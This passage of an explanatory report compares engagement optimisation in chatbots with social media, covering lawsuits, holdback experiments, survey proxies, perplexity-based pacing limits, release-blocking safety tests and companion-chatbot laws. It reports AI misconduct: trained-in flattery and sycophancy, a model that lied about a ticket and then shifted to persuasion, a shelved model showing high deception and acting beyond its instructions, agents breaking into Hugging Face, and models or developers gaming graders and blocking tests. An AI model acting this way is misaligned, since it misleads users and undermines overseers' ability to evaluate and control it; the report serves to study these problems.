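Social media researchers have the same difficulty telling cause from symptom. Lonely people go online more, and what they find there can make them lonelier, so a correlation may reflect influence in both directions. The best way around this is to randomly vary how much people use a product. Hunt Allcott and others did this in 2018 by paying some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, and found a small improvement in well-being. An equivalent trial for chatbots would pay a random half of a group of heavy users to stop for a month. It should measure what they did instead, because if they switched from ChatGPT to Instagram, we would learn little about the effect of either. Both OpenAI studies excluded people under 18,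 the group at the centre of the social media lawsuits.

### What the courts have found

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). A day earlier, a New Mexico jury found that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety, and set a penalty of $375 million. Meta said teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". It has appealed the Los Angeles verdict and said it would appeal the New Mexico one.

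Most of the later cases ended in settlements. Meta agreed in August to pay $17 billion, about a month of its 2025 revenue, to settle claims by 47 states, according to the Associated Press. The proposed terms include a hard cap on the daily time children can spend on Instagram and Facebook, no push notifications during school hours, and limits on features such as "like" counts. The second Los Angeles trial ended during jury selection in early November, when Snap, the last remaining defendant, also settled (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). None of these settlements is a finding that the products caused harm. A New Mexico judge imposed a larger penalty on Meta in October, $25 billion, but that followed a jury's finding that the company had misled users about privacy and hate speech (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social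 Media Caused Depression*, 2026).

The Los Angeles verdict is the most relevant to product objectives because the plaintiff's lawyers focused on design. Section 230, an American law, shields platforms from responsibility for what their users post, so the lawyers targeted features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which make stopping harder whatever the posts contain. Lawyers suing over chatbots may have an easier task, since OpenAI can't readily say that someone else wrote ChatGPT's replies. The verdict has limited value as scientific evidence, though. Jurors decided whether two companies had been careless and whether that had contributed to one woman's suffering, not how many users a ranking system harms. A verdict about Instagram and YouTube also doesn't show whether a chatbot's closing questions have a similar effect.

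### The case for the analogy and the case against

The case for the analogy rests on how companies learn what people want. Social media platforms observed what users did in the next few minutes, tested new versions on random groups and kept the ones that did best. On Twitter this produced a feed full of political tweets that readers said they didn't want. OpenAI chose HH in much the same way. By Kleinberg and colleagues' argument, this could happen at either company without bad intentions or advertisers, as long as people sometimes choose things that don't serve them and the company treats those choices as a guide to their interests. Chatbot companies may be even more prone to this error, because a chatbot can write whatever a particular person will respond to and because flattery can mislead people when they reflect as well as when they act on impulse. Meta has already applied the method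 to chatbots by testing its AI characters for engagement.

The argument against the comparison is that this shared method doesn't imply shared harms. Much of the harm from social media depended on other people, including rivals to be angry at, friends to envy and authors competing for attention. These are mostly absent from chatbot conversations. Many people also use a chatbot to get a job done and can see whether the code runs or the letter is finished, while a feed has no task to complete. The evidence about social media is also less conclusive than the analogy needs. Changing the feed altered how long people stayed and what they saw, but three months without ranking didn't measurably change how they felt about the other party. The prediction that chatbots will damage society because social media did therefore relies on a claim that the best experiments have so far failed to confirm.

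Each argument is strongest for a different kind of product. A companion app that earns more when people stay has a lot in common with a social media feed, while a coding agent has very little. ChatGPT is harder to place because the same person may use it to fix a spreadsheet and to talk about a divorce on the same day, and OpenAI counts both uses as one daily active user.

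## Changing what is optimised

A company that measures daily active users counts someone who wants a spreadsheet repaired the same as someone who wants to talk about a divorce. It can choose a different metric, or keep this one and rule out certain ways of raising it. Social media platforms have tried some of these corrections for years, while chatbot developers have only begun. Most of the corrections introduce a new proxy, which people can also game.

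### Waiting longer

The simplest change is to keep the metric but wait longer before measuring it. Platforms do this with a holdback, a group of users who go without new features for six to twelve months while everyone else gets them. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) combines evidence from holdbacks and other experiments, gathered at a workshop, with evidence from published papers and leaked documents. The workshop's 18 participants represented seven large platforms, three universities and an institute.

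In two of their cases, the result reversed over time. Facebook removed some of its penalties for low-quality posts, such as clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month those users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and overtaken that of the comparison group. Platforms usually decide whether to launch a feature after testing it for one or two weeks. A test that short could have favoured the worse option in both cases.

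A chatbot developer could keep some users on an old model for six months in the same way. It would release several newer models in that time, since GPT-4o alone had five major updates in its first year. The developer could therefore use the holdback to judge the direction of a year's releases, but the results would come too late to help it decide whether to ship most of them.

Long-term retention reflects attachment as well as usefulness, so GPT-4o's most devoted users would have scored very well on a six-month retention measure. The reversals at Facebook and YouTube are good evidence that quality can benefit a company in the long run, but weaker evidence that users were better off.

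### Asking people

Platforms also ask a random sample of users about a single post, for instance whether it was worth their time. Random sampling keeps the few people who press buttons constantly from having extra influence. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used such surveys. Because few people see the question, the platform trains a model to predict everyone else's answers, much as a reward model predicts preferences.

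Predictions of survey answers are poor for any one person. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and real answers, which means the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in the real ones. They can still help when averaged over millions of posts. Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts in a 15-day test in 2020, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms said at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, though Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

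A company that writes its own survey questions can manipulate the results. Answers depend heavily on wording, and people rarely give ratings below four out of five. Workshop participants observed that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial decision. They were discussing which posts to demote, but a team that wanted to release a flattering chatbot could do the same.

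Broad questions about people's lives are harder to use because changes to ranking barely affect the answers, typically shifting well-being or polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. To detect a shift of 0.05 four times out of five, a company needs about 6,300 people in each group, and for a shift of 0.01 it needs about 157,000. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its 2018 change to "meaningful social interactions" and found no difference in general well-being between people who got the change and people who were kept from it for six months.

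A small average change can hide a large effect on a few people, since a 1% change overall may be a 10% change for a tenth of users. One platform advised that "a narrow scope works". It could reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers, but could hardly change their general well-being. A chatbot developer might likewise ask whether people regret sending a message that the chatbot drafted. That would reveal some harm, but the Claude users who adopted a false belief and still rated the conversation highly would probably not report regret.

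### Holding a trait fixed

If a reward combines weighted scores for approval and accuracy, a large enough gain in approval outweighs any loss of accuracy, so training can still favour flattery. A fixed limit on flattery prevents this trade-off, because the company maximises retention only among models that stay under the limit.

Filtering out the most complimentary candidates reduces the gain on the metric. The earlier example had ten candidates and a correlation of 0.3 between compliments and retention. If the company releases the candidate with the best retention, that candidate's lead is 1.54 standard deviations and compliments rise by 0.46. If the company first discards the five most complimentary candidates and then picks the best of the rest, the lead shrinks to about 0.9 and compliments fall by about 0.6. So the company gives up around 40% of its gain to reverse the drift. With a weaker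 correlation, it would give up less.

Developers can also apply limits during training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes one that forbids any increase in agreement, and Meta used a cruder one that capped win rates, the proxy itself. But a limit restrains only the behaviour that the company measures. When Williams and colleagues screened out conversations in which their model lied about a ticket, the model relied more on talking people out of the trip. Similarly, a chatbot trained with a cap on compliments could praise users less but still take their side in a dispute with a sister.

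### The dispute over perplexity

AI companies faced the same difficulty in late 2026, when they discussed limits on how capable their models should become. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations.

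In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed using perplexity to compare developers. Developers would agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but warned that a limit on loss would give labs a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which the measure does not cover. Labs could also use the waiting time to find better ways of training models.

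*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) illustrates the size of that gap with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning is especially relevant to product objectives because rewards for approval and finished tasks enter at that stage. A cap on pretraining alone would therefore shift effort towards the stage that has produced much of the flattery and cheating.

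Loss per token is open to dispute because it depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. In a hypothetical example, two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. Pachocki expects transformative new capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, so only the second model would appear to have reached that range. Dividing the total loss by characters instead of tokens would fix the problem.

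Deliberate gaming is harder to fix. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) write that a lab could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, so it would score as less advanced than it was. They still think a perplexity limit would be good, though not as good as other ways of slowing down, and would accept it as part of a larger scheme. That is close to what Pachocki proposed, since the plan included other measurements and the post listed advances outside pretraining among the plan's weaknesses.

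### Tests that can block a release

A blocking test can stop a launch if the model behaves badly, whatever users thought of it. OpenAI promised this after the HH episode, and in September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over the model's behaviour. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported that the model was due in October and expected to appear in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

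This was one of several delays that year. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) had reported in August that OpenAI was holding back an earlier Astra model because of what it could do in cyberattacks. OpenAI also paused some frontier training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It kept a large reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, when the run met new safety and security requirements.

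The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company under heavy commercial pressure can give up a launch because of how a model behaves. It doesn't show what OpenAI would do with another flattering model like HH. Deception and overreach can embarrass OpenAI and expose it to lawsuits, and customers dislike both, but people in the A/B test seemed to enjoy HH's flattery. OpenAI also writes the tests, decides what counts as passing and chooses what to publish, so outsiders can't tell how many lesser faults remain in the models it releases.

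A good score can be misleading too. OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. But a score of zero in 300 trials would be compatible with a true rate of about 1%, or 10,000 incidents in a million such tasks. The next version, GPT-6.1, was not released, partly because it overreached. It may have been worse than its predecessor, or other tests may have found behaviour that this one missed. Either way, a company has to test every new version again.

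A developer can easily game a blocking test, even unintentionally, by resubmitting a model until it passes. If a test catches a deceptive model 90% of the time and the results are independent, a developer who submits ten slightly different versions of one has about a 65% chance of getting at least one through. Publishing the number of attempts would help, as would keeping some tests hidden from engineers.

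Blocking a model's release also leaves the company free to use it internally. In 2026, OpenAI's agents did much of their damage before the models involved reached customers. OpenAI has since added an alignment evaluation that models must pass before internal use.

### Have the scores improved?

OpenAI's published sycophancy scores fell sharply after GPT-4o. In the GPT-5 system card, from August 2025, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the new default model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early measurements on real traffic, sycophancy was less common than with GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

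That line is hard to extend to the models of late 2026 because developers use their own tests and revise them. OpenAI's 0.052 is not comparable with the 9% of Claude conversations in which Anthropic found sycophancy, since the two numbers come from different questions and different judges. A falling score may also mean that a company has trained its models on material very similar to the test. Standard tests can also miss a lot, as Williams and colleagues' experiment showed.

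The drop at GPT-5 is more convincing than a test score alone because it also appeared in live traffic and fits users' complaints that the new model was cold.

### Written standards

A developer can write down how its model should behave and reward replies that comply. A grader, usually another model, scores each reply against the relevant rule. This lets the developer reward replies that users rate poorly, such as telling a student that their essay's argument is wrong.

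A standard has little effect if something else outweighs it. By the time of HH, OpenAI already considered agreement with the Model Spec, including its rule against sycophancy, when choosing its rewards. It concluded that stating its goals wasn't enough without strong tests to back them.

Models can also learn to satisfy the grader's reading of a rule. If the rule says to offer honest criticism, a chatbot might praise an essay's thesis that Napoleon caused the French Revolution and object only to a date. A careless grader would count that as honest criticism. The o3 experiments suggest that some models will find such gaps between a rule's intent and how it is graded.

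A public standard has one advantage over a secret reward because outsiders can check the model against it. When ChatGPT urges a student who is short of money to upgrade to a paid plan, anyone can point to the rule it broke.

### Separating growth from training

Another proposal is to keep the people responsible for user numbers away from decisions about rewards. If The Information's report about engagement metrics in post-training is right, OpenAI's existing separation between research and the rest of the company did not hold.

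There is a precedent on Wall Street, where ten large investment firms in 2003 settled charges that their analysts had praised companies' shares to win banking business from them. The settlement physically separated analysts from bankers and also barred bankers from having any say in analysts' pay. An AI company could similarly stop paying post-training staff for growth in daily users. Removing the metric from the release decision would be harder, because the executive who chooses between candidate models is responsible for both growth and safety. One remedy is to let the safety team reject a candidate before anyone sees its retention figures.

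There is very little evidence on whether any of this changes a model. Separating trainers from the people who study usage also makes it harder for trainers to learn things they need to know, such as which answers fail.

### Letting users set the manner

OpenAI argued that a single default couldn't capture every preference among the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week by spring 2025. Letting people choose a personality avoids that problem. It also gives the company a clearer signal than a thumbs up, because someone who picks a blunt personality has said what they want before reading an answer they dislike.

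Most people never change such settings, so whoever sets the default decides for them. Cunningham and colleagues report that only a few percent of users at most platforms used any control over their feeds other than following accounts. When Meta let people opt in to hiding "like" counts, 0.72% did, but 35% left the counts hidden when that was the default. One platform increased the use of its controls tenfold with prompts and better placement, but only a minority used them even then.

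People can abuse controls when one person's choices affect others. On social media, groups of users report or block posts to push them down everyone's feed, and platforms respond by capping the influence of each account. A chatbot's personality setting affects only the person who chose it, unless the developer trains on these choices, in which case a vocal group of enthusiasts could shift the default for everyone.

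### Optimising for well-being

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that every provider offer at least one widely accessible, optional mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. The ordinary mode would remain for code, summaries and other tasks where users can judge the result immediately.

In the new mode, the user would choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge that does what it is told, a collaborator that thinks a problem through with them, or a coach that challenges them. The chatbot would briefly justify any pushback by citing the user's goals or evidence, and the user could overrule it. Days or weeks later, the provider would ask volunteers about regret or progress and give them established questionnaires on life satisfaction.

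Suppose a user keeps asking whether someone who rarely texts back is interested in them. "They're probably just busy" is a comforting reply, and may even be true. But if the model gives that reply every evening for two months, it helps the user avoid an unwelcome conclusion. Rating each reply separately will not penalise this.

Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of reward. The cheapest scores single replies for habits that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. The next cheapest uses a model that predicts from part of a conversation how it will turn out. The most expensive compares whole conversations by what people report later.

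The prediction model can spread a distant outcome over individual replies with a simple rule:

bonus for a reply = predicted outcome after it − predicted outcome before it

Suppose the predicted chance that the user will end up with little regret is 40%. A soothing reply lowers it to 35% and earns a bonus of −0.05. A question about what the user would need to see before giving up then raises it to 60% and earns +0.25. The bonuses add up to 0.20, the difference between the first and last predictions, so the chatbot can't earn more by reaching the same final prediction less directly. It can still earn too much if it learns how to fool the predictor.

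A chatbot optimised to reduce users' regret can game that target. It can reduce regret by helping people decide well, but also by persuading them afterwards that they did, and flattery is an effective way to persuade them. The measure would need a check on the outcome that doesn't depend on the user's opinion, such as whether they paid off the debt they had asked about.

Critics can object that well-being is too noisy and private to measure. Anderson and colleagues agree that it is difficult, and propose minimal, opt-in follow-ups that protect privacy. They also reply that optimising for engagement and approval already affects people's lives, and nobody checks how. The platforms' experience strengthens the objection, because even large changes to a feed hardly affected users' well-being. A chatbot's advice on a divorce might have more influence than the order of someone's posts. But Anderson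 and colleagues cite a study in which people readily followed personal advice from AI and their well-being didn't improve. Developers should probably begin as the proposal does, by using follow-ups to evaluate models, and train on them only after showing that the answers reflect well-being.

One objection to the mode is that it is paternalistic, because a company would be imposing its own idea of a good life. Making the mode optional and reversible answers much of this objection, though the proposal acknowledges that defaults and labels can still steer people. But if people turn the mode on as rarely as they hid their "like" counts, it will reach few of those it was designed for, and someone absorbed in a flattering conversation has little reason to turn it on.

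In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) spent six months following 18 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support, through interviews and diaries. Their findings show why judging single replies isn't enough. Most participants had started with work or school tasks and gradually moved on to personal matters. One noticed this shift only when wondering "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?" But many had turned to a chatbot because they couldn't afford a therapist or didn't want to burden friends. A chatbot that keeps telling them to seek help elsewhere may score well on a grader's checklist but leave them with nobody to talk to. The sample is small and includes only people who already relied on chatbots, so it can't show how common these experiences are.

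### What the law requires

The laws now in force mostly regulate what a chatbot tells people and how it handles a crisis, and leave the company free to choose what it optimises the chatbot for.

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, and exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service. Operators must say that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it is human, and must have a published procedure for dealing with talk of suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take steps to prevent sexually explicit material. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

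The original bill would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use, but legislators removed that clause before the bill passed. The clause was the part of the bill closest to product objectives, and also the hardest to enforce, since good answers encourage more use too.

New York's law, which has applied since November 2025, defines an AI companion partly by behaviour, including whether the system remembers past conversations and asks unprompted emotional questions. Operators must refer users who show signs of suicidal thoughts to crisis services. They must also remind every user at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours if it continues, that they aren't talking to a person. The state can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. In Fang and colleagues' trial, the heaviest user averaged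 28 minutes a day with ChatGPT, so the three-hour reminder would rarely, if ever, have appeared.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to regulating engagement design. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. This ban applies whether the distortion is the system's aim or only its effect. The Act also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social and economic circumstances. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Since August 2026 chatbots have had to disclose that they are AI unless this is obvious.

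An ordinary engagement trick, such as a teaser that keeps someone talking for another 98 seconds, would be unlikely to meet the "significant harm" threshold, even if the chatbot used one every night. A regulator would have a better case against a chatbot that had learned to identify vulnerable users and encourage them to take drugs, but would first have to find those conversations among millions of ordinary ones.
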